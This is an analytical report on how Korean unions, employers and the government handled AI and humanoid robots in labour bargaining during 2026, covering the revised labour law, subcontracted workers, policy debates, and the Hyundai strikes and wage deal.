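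The scheme deals poorly with safety. Read literally, the condition about staffing plans applies to the whole right-hand column, so a company that planned no transfers could test a walking robot among its workers without having to discuss safety. The ministry is very unlikely to have intended this. A union could argue that protection from injury is an ordinary working condition, which it can raise without a special rule about management decisions.

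Using the same robot at the Metaplant in Georgia creates no duty to bargain with the KMWU, because the plant's workers have a different employer. The duty would arise only from effects in Korea. If Hyundai moved a model from Ulsan to Georgia and planned to end a shift at Ulsan, it would have to bargain over the worker transfers, whether people or robots built the car in America. The shipbuilders may face the same question even without robots, because their growing American business could lead to restructuring in Korea.

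So even a well-documented plan for thousands of robots at the Metaplant would not be enough. The chapter would need evidence of what Hyundai meant to do with its Korean workforce. A general fear that work will move abroad is reasonable, but it is only a "possibility" as the ministry uses the term.

An office assistant such as GM Korea's Glean may affect working conditions without transferring anyone. If staff use it only to search for documents, there is probably nothing to bargain over. But if managers plan to count each person's use of it in appraisals that decide pay, the company would have to bargain over the appraisal rules, though it could keep the tool. A memo setting out the new rules would be good evidence of such a plan. The ministry's examples for new technology cover transfers, jobs, hours and safety, but not appraisals or monitoring, so a union objecting to software used for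 either purpose would have to argue from the general test.

### Why subcontractors matter

The subcontractors' employees who sequence parts today have the most reason to worry about Atlas, but they may be unable to use any of this against Hyundai. To bargain with Hyundai over the robot, they first have to show that Hyundai is their employer for this purpose, and then that a change in their working conditions is objectively expected.

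The Supreme Court's ruling of 21 May 2026 shows how much depended on the first of these under the old law. The published text masks the parties' names, but the case is the KMWU's suit against Hyundai Heavy Industries. In April and May 2016 the union asked the shipbuilder five times to bargain with its subcontractors' workers. The company refused because it had no employment contract with them, and ten years later the court agreed. The majority kept the old rule for old cases, reasoning that legislators had chosen to widen the definition without making the change retroactive, and that courts should interpret the new wording in cases that arise under it. The ruling therefore does not block claims made since 10 March.

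The four dissenters would have ordered bargaining on some subjects even under the old law, and their reasoning is the most useful guide to how a court might treat a parts sorter. They asked who can actually decide each subject. They reasoned that when a subcontractor closes, only the shipbuilder can make its successor hire the workers, so the shipbuilder should have to bargain over that. They also considered whether the workers use the principal's equipment, follow its production plan and do work essential to its business.

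On this reasoning, someone who sorts parts all day inside a Hyundai plant has a strong claim, because Hyundai decides whether a robot takes over the racks and the subcontractor has no say. The claim would be weaker for a worker at an outside warehouse that serves several manufacturers. The shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean faced a similar dispute in March, according to The Asia Business Daily. Its status as an employer was fairly clear for firms that work only in its yard, but disputed for caterers and others that also serve other sites. Courts don't have to follow a dissent, though the new definition uses almost the same words as the dissenters' test.

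Subcontracted workers may find it harder to prove that a change is expected. Hyundai needs a transfer plan to move its own employees, but it may only need to let a contract expire to replace a subcontractor's employees. The evidence would then be in a purchasing file that records a decision not to renew the contract or to order fewer hours, and the subcontractor might learn of that decision only shortly before its workers did. A test based on staffing plans therefore suits Hyundai's own employees much better than subcontracted workers.

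Workers also face the single-representative rule, which the KMWU wants repealed. In February 2026 the cabinet approved an enforcement decree with separate criteria for dividing bargaining units between principals and subcontractors, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Yellow Envelope Act Approved at Cabinet Meeting*. IndustriALL complains that the ministry still treats all subcontract workers as a single unit, which could leave small unions without a voice. For example, a few dozen parts sorters might have a representative who puts paint shop wages ahead of their concerns.

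### The first claims and rulings

The KMWU submitted its demands as soon as the Act took effect. IndustriALL reported that 58 KMWU branches, with more than 20,000 subcontract workers, had submitted demands to 18 principal employers, while The Asia Business Daily reported 16 employers on 12 March. Neither explained its count. The newspaper referred to "16 major primary contractors", so it may have left out two smaller ones, and IndustriALL may have included later demands. The figure of 18 is more likely to be the union's own, because the KMWU belongs to IndustriALL. The newspaper's figure of 407 subcontractor unions on the first day appears to cover all unions and industries.

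The talks were mainly about issues other than robots. At Hanwha Ocean, subcontractors' unions asked for a 650% bonus, holiday pay and more paid leave. The president of the rival FKMTU said its members were starting with health and safety and hoped to widen the talks gradually.

Companies responded differently. Hanwha Ocean accepted further requests until 17 March and planned to discuss whether to hold one set of talks or several. POSCO also took requests until that date, but it was still examining whether it had enough control to count as an employer and wanted the Central Labor Relations Commission to decide. These are probably the two companies that IndustriALL said had acknowledged receipt. Hyundai Steel refused to accept the documents, although courts had already recognised it as a principal employer. The union had to send them by fax and post.

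Few talks followed. In June, KCTU president Yang Kyung-soo said negotiations had begun at fewer than 10 of some 500 workplaces, according to The Herald Business' *A Kospi of 8,000 is not a happiness index for workers*. He was calling a general strike over the delay at the time, so he had reason to define "begun" strictly. The public sector was hardly quicker. A KCTU spokesperson said that only two of more than 240 local governments, Hwaseong and Jeonju, had agreed to bargain.

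The labour commissions, which rule on employer status before the courts do, have been fairly favourable to subcontractors' workers. By late July, according to Shin & Kim, they were telling principals in most subcontracting arrangements, outside parts of the public sector, to bargain at least over safety or the working environment. The firm expected the courts to settle the matter. Under the commissions' approach, the parts sorters could probably make a carmaker discuss how fast robot carts may pass them in the aisle well before they could make it discuss being replaced by the carts.

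Hyundai Steel eventually reached an agreement with unions at four of its subsidiaries on 10 September, its first under the revised law, as Ahn (2026) reported in *Hyundai Steel reaches first deal under revised labor law*. Three days later, Kim (2026) found in *Nine major hospitals recognized as employers of subcontracted workers* that none of the nine had begun bargaining with their cleaners, security guards and maintenance staff, despite having been recognized as their employers. These cases all concerned who the employer is, which is a separate question from what a company must bargain over when it brings in AI. Shin & Kim wrote in September that answering the second question would take further decisions by the commissions and the courts.

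## The confederation's AI policy and the objections to the demands

The labour ministry's guidelines do not require companies to bargain over the decision to adopt AI, so the KMWU has good reason to seek help outside company talks. Its confederation, the KCTU, handles most national policy issues and also receives most of the criticism.

### Talks with the labour ministry

The KCTU and the Ministry of Employment and Labor launched a consultative body on 11 February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Launches Labor-Government Consultative Body with KCTU* describes a monthly working group, a quarterly meeting of deputy leaders, and subcommittees for particular sectors. The ministry's director general for labour policy and the KCTU's director of planning sit on the working group. KCTU vice-president Lee Yang-su and vice-minister Kwon Chang-jun attended the launch, and Kwon called the body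 the first regular structure for discussing policy with the confederation.

The ministry regards the body as a channel for exchanging views, with no power to settle policy. Jung describes it more generously, as a place to "discuss and seek agreement on key labor issues". The ministry's description is probably more accurate. It had opened a similar channel with the rival Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU) two days earlier and planned another with employers for 24 February, and it could hardly promise all three groups what they wanted.

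At the launch, Lee Yang-su asked the government to take on responsibilities "that go beyond the level of individual enterprises". The KMWU needs this because the workers most exposed to robots often work for subcontractors, and because the right to refuse AI, which Park Sang-man wants, would require a new law. The ministry also writes the guidelines on when employers must bargain, so regular access to its officials could be valuable, though it does not seem to have helped much so far. In June, after four months of talks, KCTU president Yang Kyung-soo complained that the ministry's guidelines and decree were "neutralizing the law" on bargaining with principal employers, as Kim Nam-hee (2026) reported in *KCTU President "The Lee Jae Myung administration has only an AI growth strategy"*. The ministry's September guidelines disappointed the unions again.

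The KCTU also has an AI response team. The reports by Jung and The Asia Business Daily on the February launch do not mention it, so they do not show when the KCTU formed it, who sits on it or whether it prepares the talks. The KCTU officials they name hold general posts.

### A committee on AI without the KCTU

The Economic, Social and Labor Council, which brings together unions, employers and the government to advise the president, has set up a separate forum on AI. This Committee on Labor-Management Coexistence in the AI Transition will spend a year studying how AI is changing workplaces and employment. According to a summary of The Korea Times' *Korea launches tripartite committee to tackle AI's impact on labor*, its chair is Hwang Deok-soon, a former presidential secretary for jobs. Of the other 16 members, three represent labour, three management, four the government and six the public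 interest.

The KCTU is almost certainly not among them. It left the council's predecessor in 1999 and has not formally taken part in central bodies of this kind since, according to 이꽃맘's *민주노총 경사노위 참여 논의, 정족수 미달로 무산* (2026). 서울신문's *민주노총, 27년 만에 노사정 대화 복귀하나* (2026) notes that the KCTU's return would give the council both confederations, which implies that it now has only one. Labour's three seats therefore probably belong to the FKTU's side, leaving the KMWU unrepresented in the national forum closest to its demands.

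The KCTU's leadership tried to change this on 17 September, when it agreed to join talks on a single subject, a bill to relax labour rules in new "mega special zones". These were its first three-way talks since the pandemic negotiations of 2020, according to *민주노총, 메가특구 사회적 대화 참여키로* (한, 2026). It also proposed joining the council itself if the council made decisions by consensus, guaranteed places for industrial unions and changed its name. The guaranteed places could have given the KMWU its own seat.

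The proposal went to an assembly of delegates on 7 October. About 1,100 of 1,766 delegates had registered, but so many walked out before the vote that the assembly fell some 90 short of its quorum of 787. Supporters argued that unions cannot settle industrial change through talks with individual companies alone. Opponents feared that a union without enough power would be steered within a framework the government had chosen. Kim Mi-ok, who heads the KMWU's organisation at the logistics company Hyundai Glovis, wanted the KCTU to abandon even the talks on special zones, because she thought taking part would only lend legitimacy to a government and employers already on the same side. Her motion failed, but it shows that some KMWU officers distrust the forum in which their union might gain a seat.

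Events gave the opponents some support. Kim Yong-hun (2026) reports in *KCTU runoff begins Sunday as candidates clash over social dialogue* that the ruling party introduced its special zones bill, including the labour exemptions, while the talks were still under way. However, 이꽃맘 reports that 87.8% of respondents to a survey of KCTU members favoured negotiations of this general kind, though many distrusted the existing council.

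The KCTU's leadership election may decide the matter. Yang, who wants to join the council, faces Eom Gil-yong, who wants direct talks with the government without employers, in a runoff from 6 to 10 December (소, 2026, *민주노총, 10일까지 차기 위원장 결선 투표*). Yang won 226,661 votes in the first round and Eom won 199,182. The two eliminated candidates, who won 170,332 votes between them, both support Eom. If the same people vote again, Yang needs about 42% of the eliminated candidates' voters to win.

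Even a victory for Yang might not put AI high on the agenda. Kim Yong-hun's list of the subjects Yang wants to negotiate includes a four-day week and a later retirement age, but not AI. Eom has criticised the leadership for having no strategy for industrial change, according to 이꽃맘's *민주노총 위원장 선거 4파전* (2026). Eom's preference for direct talks would fit the existing ministry channel but leave the KCTU outside the AI committee.

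### Agreement, assessment and a share of the wealth

Yang has described what he wants from AI policy mostly in public appearances. At a press conference on 5 February, he called agreement with the union over changes at work "common sense", according to 이준희's report. He also proposed a labour impact assessment, modelled on the environmental assessments done before building projects.

This sounds like the KMWU's joint impact assessment but would probably be wider in scope. The KMWU wants a company and its union to study a particular system, whereas Yang spoke of how government labour policy affects employment and of long-term effects on whole industries. An obvious subject for such an assessment would be the government's plan of 29 June for three "mega projects", in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres. A week later, 장석준 (2026) asked in *'3대 메가 프로젝트'라는 피지컬AI, 한국 노동운동은 왜 침묵하는가* why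 the labour movement was silent about the plan.

Yang went further in a television debate on 24 February. When the robotics professor Han Jae-kwon argued that skilled workers should get new jobs teaching robots, Yang agreed and added that their skill was valuable for training physical AI. He said society should recognise that workers, and the public whose writing and other work trains AI models, have a right to share in the resulting wealth. The government could then use the money to create good jobs.

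Hong Myung-gyo, an activist with the group Platform C, quotes the exchange in *민주노총, '사회적 대화 참여'가 아니라 '전략 없음'이 문제다!* (2026) and strongly disagrees with Yang. He argues that workers who sell their skills as training data are selling the raw material for their own replacement. He says unions should instead demand the right to refuse the collection of such data, and employers should need workers' consent before introducing an algorithm. Hong thinks that Yang has turned a right to control technology into a bargaining chip, and that the KCTU has no strategy on AI.

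The two positions are closer than Hong suggests, because a union that can refuse to supply data can also name a price for it. Without a right to refuse, Yang has no obvious way to make a company pay. The KMWU's clause against secret monitoring doesn't provide that right, because a company that openly filmed an assembler's hands to train a robot would comply with it.

By June, Yang was calling AI "an irresistible trend" and asking for consultation with workers first, with separate forums for workplaces, industries and the whole country. "Consultation" is weaker than the "agreement" he wanted in February, but the June article is a machine translation, so the change in wording may come from the translation.

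### Whose jobs the unions protect

ITIF, an American think tank, argued in March 2026 that the KCTU's policy would protect existing jobs at the expense of future workers. Its best evidence is the uneven spread of union membership. According to the labour ministry figures it cites, nearly 72% of public-sector workers and roughly 35% of workers in firms with 300 or more employees are union members. The share falls to 1.3% in workplaces with 30 to 99 workers and 0.1% in firms with fewer than 30.

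Unions will therefore tend to seek rules that suit people with stable, well-paid jobs. ITIF argues that if those rules slow the spread of AI, they will hurt younger and non-regular workers, as well as an economy that badly needs to produce more with fewer people. Korea's output per hour worked is about 70 to 75% of the American level, and its working-age population will soon shrink sharply.

This is a serious objection to demands that protect only current staff, such as a ban on dismissals, but a weaker one to the KMWU as a whole, which spent much of 2026 trying to bargain for subcontractors' workers. Low membership in small firms can also be an argument for national rules like those the KCTU wants. An employee of a firm with 20 people will probably never have a collective agreement with an AI clause, so any protection has to come from such rules.

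ITIF objects to rules that make employers ask permission. That objection counts against Park's legal veto and the chapters' demands for agreement, but not against the KMWU's common text. Yang's remark that agreement is common sense gives employers some reason to suspect that a compulsory assessment would become a veto in practice.

The assessment need not cause much delay. Kim Sang-yu, the lawyer who explained the ministry's guideline, advises companies to work out early which tasks AI will remove or create and how it will change workloads and hours. He also wants personnel and legal departments involved before the plan is final. This advice covers most of the KMWU's proposed joint assessment, except for the union's participation. A company that follows it would lose little time by sharing the results with the union, although the two sides might then disagree about them.

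ITIF's point about training exposes a real weakness in the union's programme. ITIF cites OECD figures showing that only 13% of Korean adults take part in learning, against an OECD average of 40%, and that only 42% of Korean firms using AI report training staff to work with it. The KMWU's AI demands, as the press reported them, include nothing on retraining. An employment guarantee works much better if a company can teach a displaced assembler to do another job, and an employer would accept a training clause more easily than a veto.

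ITIF's claim that AI is spreading too slowly in Korea is less convincing. In a policy paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, Jang Ji-yeon reports that 51.8% of Korean workers have used generative AI for work, about twice the American figure of 26.5%. She also cites an adoption rate of 28% among Korean firms with ten or more employees, the highest in the OECD. These figures do not measure how well people use AI, so productivity may still lag, but they make it hard to believe that unions are generally keeping AI out of Korean workplaces.

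### The president and the Luddites

The best-known objection came from President Lee Jae Myung, soon after the Hyundai chapter's January statement on Atlas. At a meeting in the presidential office that month, Lee said a union seemed to have declared it would keep robots out of production sites. He supposed this was partly a tactic, but said people had to adapt quickly and recalled the movement to smash machines when steam engines arrived. Hong, who quotes these remarks, accuses Lee of speaking for capital.

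Lee was alluding to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. He also used the image of a "cart that is rolling toward you", which The Korea Times asked Park about in April. The comparison implies that the technology will come whatever unions do, so workers who put their energy into resisting it will be less ready when it arrives. His government has a large stake in this view. Jang reports that it is setting up a growth fund of more than 100 trillion won over five years, and that South Korea produced one "notable" AI model in 2024, compared with 40 in the United States.

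Park replied, "We are not against technology," and argued that the union objects to companies introducing it unilaterally. The common text supports his claim, since a union that wanted to stop AI would be unlikely to ask for advance notice and a joint study. But the Hyundai chapter's demand in March that the company abandon the Atlas plan does not support it. Park also weakened his case by warning in the same interview about a "Luddite-style movement", which gave his critics the comparison he was rejecting.

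The comparison with the Luddites is loose, because they attacked machines that were already in use, while the Hyundai chapter wanted to negotiate over robots that had no arrival date at any Korean plant. Lee's advice to adapt also leaves open who pays for it. Workers cannot move to another line on their own, because the company controls the vacancies and the training. An agreement reached before the robots arrive is one way to secure both.

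Yang himself describes AI as irresistible, so he and Lee disagree less about whether it will come than about the terms on which it should. Lee took a milder line at a meeting with KCTU leaders on 10 April. He saw no need for "excessive fear" about job losses and wanted a measured response that included labour's views, according to GDELT Cloud's *South Korea's Lee says no "excessive fear" over AI job losses* (2026).

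Hong regards automation as a business project whose speed and form people can choose. He rejects the premise, shared by Yang and Lee, that it is a law of nature. No Korean union can stop humanoid robots from improving, but Hyundai chose to start Atlas on parts sequencing and could instead start it on more dangerous work, as Park proposes.

### The employers' federation

The Korea Enterprises Federation (KEF) put its case more gently. Its chairman, Sohn Kyung-shik, called for labour and management to cooperate on AI when he addressed the International Labour Organization's conference in Geneva on 10 June. *KEF chairman urges cooperative labor relations in AI transformation at ILO* (Nam, 2026) reports that he wanted more vocational training and investment in infrastructure, and that he asked companies to make every effort to ensure job security. He also said Korea urgently needed to loosen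 its strong protections for regular workers and its standard working hours. His complaint about excessive union demands concerned bonuses, mainly at Samsung Electronics, and Nam reports nothing from the speech about notice, joint assessments or robots.

There is a good argument for Sohn's position on flexibility. A company that does not know how many people it will need in five years may hesitate to hire regular employees whom it cannot easily dismiss, and may use subcontractors or buy more machines instead. If so, strong protection for current regular employees makes it harder for others to be hired as regular employees, which is also ITIF's worry.

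But looser rules would not oblige companies to hire. They would mainly shift the risk of a wrong forecast from the company to its employees, just as robots give companies a new reason to cut jobs. Sohn's appeal for job security would depend on goodwill, while the Kia chapter wants an enforceable guarantee. A fairer exchange might let the company move people between jobs more freely if it promises in writing to keep them employed and preserve their pay.

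The KEF made such an exchange harder in September by asking to keep transfers out of compulsory bargaining, although transfers are among the subjects on which Sohn's cooperation would matter most. Employers can cite their constitutional rights, and the dispute over Glean that Kwon described at GM Korea shows that they also fear for productivity. Neither is a reason for them to avoid discussing where displaced workers will go.

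### Korean evidence on jobs

The disagreement is partly about facts, but most Korean figures on AI and work concern software, and Hyundai has not yet used Atlas at any Korean plant. *S. Korea: Experts call for targeted support for vulnerable workers* (Cho Min-jung, 2026) describes a survey in which 71% of firms reported that AI had replaced some human tasks.

| Evidence | Result | Bearing on factory work |
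|---|---|---|
| Official employment figures, January 2026 (Jung) | 27,986,000 employed, up 108,000 in a year | Slight, because the total covers all industries and causes |
| Survey of firms (Cho Min-jung) | 71% report that AI replaced some tasks, roughly 10% of them | Unclear, because AI can mean office software or robots |
| Estimate of exposure to generative AI (Jang) | 9.8% of the employed in work it could automate, 15.9% in work it could assist | Little, because it leaves out physical robots |
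| OECD analysis (ITIF) | Little effect on total employment so far | Little, because it concerns whole economies |
| Robot density (ITIF) | 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Direct, but it does not measure jobs lost |

ITIF cites the employment figures to argue that AI has not caused large-scale job losses in Korea. That is a fair reading of the total, which rose by about 0.4%. But the same figures show a fall of 98,000 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, the largest since the current classification began in 2013. The rest of the economy must have gained about 206,000 jobs, so total employment can rise even when work exposed to AI is lost. A ministry official told Jung that AI could be one reason for slower hiring in those services, but this was a guess about a single month and concerned office professions.

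The survey result is a percentage of firms and cannot be read as a share of jobs, because it counts a firm with 30 employees the same as one with 30,000. It also does not show what firms do with the time AI frees. If AI takes over 10% of the tasks in a ten-person office, it frees about as much time as one full-time job, and the company might drop one post, leave the next vacancy unfilled or give everyone more work.

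Cho Min-jung also reports that employment among people in their 20s and 30s has declined since 2023. This is relevant to the argument between ITIF and the unions because a company that avoids dismissals will cut hiring first, which affects young people before current employees. But the decline alone does not show that AI is the cause. Korea has fewer young people each year, and a weak economy also reduces hiring. A better test would compare people of the same age in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, before and after the technology spread. Even a clear result among young programmers, for example, would be weak evidence about car assembly.

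The 9.8% and 15.9% in Jang's estimate come to about 2.7 million and 4.4 million people on the January employment figures. Generative AI could automate or assist their work, but many of them may keep their jobs. The estimate does not cover machines that lift and fit parts, so it could easily understate the risk to an assembler's job. It could also overstate the immediate risk to an accountant's job, because the employer might use generative AI to take on more clients.

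Hong offers a reason to expect robots to spread more slowly than office software. He argues that AI does calculation and routine administration well, but that jobs such as cleaning, maintenance and care require dexterity and responses to unexpected events, which are difficult or expensive to automate. He expects physical AI to make people work harder, by tracking their movements and breaks to the second, more than to replace them, but he gives no figures for this. Car assembly also suits robots better than work in a private kitchen or a hospital ward does, because a factory can arrange its parts and floor to suit the machine.

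Robot density is the only measure in the table that directly concerns factories. ITIF's figure, from the International Federation of Robotics' 2024 report, fits the range Park gave and means about one industrial robot for every ten manufacturing workers.

Despite this lead, ITIF warns that Korea must keep automating because China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, more than half of the world total. The comparison is misleading because China has far more factory workers and would install more robots even at a much lower density. The figure shows how large a competitor Korean manufacturers face, but not that KMWU members have held them back.

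Past experience may also be a poor guide to what comes next. Hyundai's Metaplant in Georgia has about 5,200 robots per 10,000 workers, roughly five times the Korean average, and Korean unions have no experience with robots at that density. According to ITIF, the labour ministry plans to survey AI's effects by industry and occupation in 2026. The surveys would be most useful to both sides if they measured the effects of robots separately from those of office software, and counted workers who lose their posts separately from young people whom companies never hire.

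## What the 2026 negotiations produced

Hyundai Motor's workers went on strike 15 times in the summer of 2026 and then approved a deal. According to the company, both sides accept in the deal that robots are essential. Hyundai promised to share information about new technology and to hire 500 people. As far as press accounts show, it did not agree to assess AI systems jointly with the union, and it did not guarantee anyone's job.

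### From the strike plan to the first walkouts

The KMWU announced on 10 June that it would call a general strike on 15 July unless employers protected jobs in the shift to AI and principal employers bargained with subcontractors' workers, according to Edaily's *총파업 불 지피는 완성차 노조* (2026).

The Hyundai chapter was already following its own timetable because its wage talks had broken down. On 24 June, 34,371 members voted to strike, according to *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%* (양, 2026). That was 86.65% of the whole membership and 92% of those who voted. Two days later, the chapter and the company still agreed to rebuild Plant 1 and Line 42 at Ulsan. Demolition will start in September 2027, according to Herald Business, so this project will probably move far more Hyundai workers out of their jobs in the next few years than Atlas will.

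Hyundai's chief executive, Choi Young-il, asked on 29 June to resume the wage talks. The chapter agreed to meet on 2 July but also decided to refuse overtime and Saturday work from 6 July (양 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 7월6일부터 특근 거부···2일 교섭 재개*). By 7 July the two sides had moved a little closer on pay and bonuses but still disagreed on the retirement age and hiring (양 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*). On 8 July the chapter rejected a second improved pay offer, which it called deceitful to its members, Edaily reported.

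### The special agreement of early July

Talks on AI seemed to be going better than talks on pay. On 6 July, Edaily reported in *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) that Hyundai Motor and its union were close to a special agreement on the transition to new kinds of vehicle. The agreement would cover the introduction of AI, the running of electric-vehicle plants, in-house battery production and the hydrogen fuel cell business.

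The headline uses the word for consultation, not agreement, so Hyundai could still have gone ahead over the chapter's objections. This was much weaker than "not a single robot" without agreement. But a duty to consult specifically on AI would have gone further than the general duty that labour-management councils already have, especially if it applied before the company decided.

The agreement does not seem to have survived in that form. On 3 August the chapter was still demanding that Hyundai be obliged to consult it before introducing AI or robots, according to 설 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령*, which it would have had little reason to do if the July text had settled the point. The August deal, as the company described it, includes a promise to share information and respond jointly to change, and the main press accounts do not mention batteries, hydrogen or a special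 agreement. The negotiators most likely reduced the July text to that promise and dropped the duty to consult. They may also have signed a separate document that the company left out of its summary, as Kia's negotiators signed a separate accord on jobs.

### Fifteen strikes

The walkouts began on 13 July with stoppages of two hours a shift and ended with a full-day strike on 21 August.

| Dates | Length for each shift | Running total |
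|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | 2 hours a day | 6 hours |
| 20–22 July | 4 hours a day | 18 hours |
| 29–31 July | 4 hours a day | 30 hours |
| August, before the 21st | 22 hours over five strikes | 52 hours |
| 21 August | 8 hours, a full shift | 60 hours |

설 gives the dates and lengths of the July strikes. The August row follows from the totals of 15 strikes and 60 hours in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026). Some reports give 120 hours because they count both of Hyundai's shifts, each of which stopped for 60 hours.

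The KMWU's own strike fell on the third day of this series. IndustriALL's announcement the day before gave the union's membership as 180,000, but this is not a count of the people who stopped work. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, since Hyundai's workers were already stopping for two hours a shift that day over their own claim. The strike was mainly about subcontractors' workers, who earn 65.2% of what directly employed workers do, according to a labour ministry survey cited by IndustriALL. The second item on the list of demands covered both protection against AI and industry-wide bargaining.

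*Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) dates the start of the strike to 15 July and exaggerates in presenting it as a strike against Atlas. Robots were part of the dispute, and *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) counts new technology among the key issues that delayed a deal. But 최 lists the main disputes as pay and performance bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers, the retirement age and the regular bonus. The company had also not scheduled a humanoid robot for any plant where the strikers worked.

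At the start of August, Hyundai offered a base-pay rise of 89,000 won a month, a performance bonus of 350% of monthly pay plus 10 million won, and 15 shares. The chapter wanted a base-pay rise of 149,600 won, 30% of net profit, and a regular bonus raised to 800%. An unnamed car industry expert told 설 that the chapter usually opens with excessive demands and settles for less, but that unions had learned to hold out from the bonus deal at Samsung Electronics.

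On 21 August both shifts stopped work for a full eight hours, the first such strike at Hyundai since 2016. Around 40,000 employees took part, according to union figures that AFP quoted in The New Indian Express' *Hyundai reaches tentative deal with workers after strikes* (2026). The KMWU held a joint rally of car workers outside the company's headquarters in Seoul the same day. The following Monday the chapter returned to the talks and postponed the shorter strikes it had planned for that week. The negotiators reached a tentative deal early on Tuesday 25 August, 111 days after their first meeting.

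### Two estimates of the lost sales

Newspapers published three figures for what the strikes cost Hyundai in sales, though two of them are nearly the same.

| Estimate | Attributed to | In won |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.3 trillion won, or 55,200 vehicles | Industry sources, in The Korea Times | 2.3 trillion |
| About $1.6 billion | The news agency Newsis, in The New Indian Express | About 2.2 trillion |
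| More than 1 trillion won | Lee | 1 trillion |

The first estimate, from The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), works out to 460 vehicles for each of the 120 hours, at nearly 42 million won per vehicle. The Newsis figure differs from it almost entirely because of rounding and the exchange rate.

Lee's figure is harder to explain. It may be out of date. Half of the strike hours fell in July, and half of 2.3 trillion won is 1.15 trillion, so "more than 1 trillion" would have been about right in early August. It could also leave out cars that Hyundai expected to build later in the year. In any case, lost sales overstate lost profits, because a company that does not build a car does not buy its parts, and a customer who waits two months for a new Tucson still pays for it. The larger estimate is about 5% of Hyundai's second-quarter revenue of 49.2 trillion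 won. Investors hardly reacted to the end of the strikes. On the day of the deal, Hyundai's shares were flat while the wider market fell 2%, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026).

### The Hyundai deal and the ballot

The deal raises base pay by 100,000 won (about $72) a month, including the automatic increase for seniority. Each worker also receives a bonus of 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 shares and 500,000 won in welfare points. Hyundai agreed to withdraw ten damages claims and asset seizures over unlawful acts during union activity, according to *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026).

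The chapter got much less on its two other main demands. The negotiators left the regular bonus to the 2027 talks. Hyundai will raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the law changes, and it will not extend the "wage peak" system, which cuts the pay of older workers in their last years. The company would have to follow a new legal retirement age anyway, so the wage peak promise is the valuable part.

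The August strikes improved the pay settlement. Compared with the offer at the start of the month, members gained 11,000 won a month in base pay, another half a month's pay in bonus and 2.7 million won in cash. Average base pay at Hyundai is 40.45 million won a year, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), so the extra bonus and cash come to about 4.4 million won, whereas 30 unpaid hours on strike cost a worker roughly 600,000 won. The strikes may not have caused the whole improvement, since a company usually keeps something back for the last round of talks, but members had good reason to think they gained more from striking than they lost in wages.

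Members voted on 31 August.

| Result | Members | Share of the 39,638 members |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 19,183 | 48.4% |
| Against | 11,914 | 30.1% |
| Invalid | 69 | 0.2% |
| Did not vote | 8,472 | 21.4% |

The deal passed with 19,183 of the 31,166 votes cast, or 61.55%. The World Socialist Web Site, which has no sympathy for the union, gives the same count from the KMWU's announcement. Less than half of all members voted in favour, which would not have been enough to approve a strike. Ten weeks earlier, in June, 34,371 members had voted to strike. Turnout fell from 94% in that vote to 79% in the vote on the deal. This was hardly an enthusiastic endorsement, though after almost six weeks of strikes some members may have stayed at home because they expected the deal to pass.

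### What Hyundai agreed about AI

This account of the AI terms comes mostly from Hyundai's own summary. According to the company, management and the union both consider physical AI and robotics essential to Hyundai's competitiveness and survival. They agreed to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes" and to respond jointly to changes in the industry. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) adds that they will also work together to raise productivity and improve workplace rules.

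Hyundai's promise to share information about "new projects" is the closest the deal comes to the advance notice the KMWU demanded. It is broader in one way, because "new projects" could include a factory or a battery plant as well as an AI system. But the published terms do not require Hyundai to inform the chapter before it decides on a project, or even before the machines arrive. A quarterly presentation on projects already under way would probably satisfy them. "New projects" also does not obviously include appraisal software, which the KMWU's text covered by naming personnel management.

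"Jointly respond" is vague enough that a union chapter could read it as a right to negotiate over each robot, and a manager could read it as a duty on the union to help introduce the robots. The summary names no committee, deadline or way to settle a dispute over what the words require. If Hyundai announced in 2028 that 20 Atlas robots would start sorting parts at Ulsan the following month, the chapter could complain that the company had not been transparent, but it would struggle to prove a breach.

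The 500 jobs are much more definite. Hyundai will hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, which anyone can check. However, 권 and 황 report that more than 2,000 production workers reach retirement age every year. More than 4,000 would therefore leave over two years, and the new recruits would replace at most one in eight. Unless Hyundai also hires under other agreements, its production workforce will shrink by at least 3,500 people, even if it dismisses no one and brings no robots to Korea.

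If the law raised the retirement age to 65 at once, most of those departures would stop for several years and the 500 recruits would add to the workforce. Hyundai would also lose its easiest way to make room for robots. Legislators would more likely raise the age in stages, and the company would still have some departures each year, but far fewer than now.

The timing of the hires is a little odd, because the first recruits arrive around the time that Hyundai starts to demolish Plant 1 and Line 42, when it will already have many workers to place elsewhere. *현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도* (함, 2026) credits the two sides with creating jobs despite this. Hyundai evidently expects to need new production workers in Korea at the end of the decade, which is some reassurance for the chapter and makes the hires an easy promise for the company.

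### Kia, GM Korea and the rest of the industry

Kia's negotiators reached their own deal later on 25 August. Its pay terms nearly match Hyundai's. Base pay rises by 100,000 won, and three separate bonuses add up to 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, the same total as at Hyundai. Kia workers also receive 47 shares in their company, compared with 15 for Hyundai workers. Talks at Kia had broken down at one point, but the chapter did not strike.

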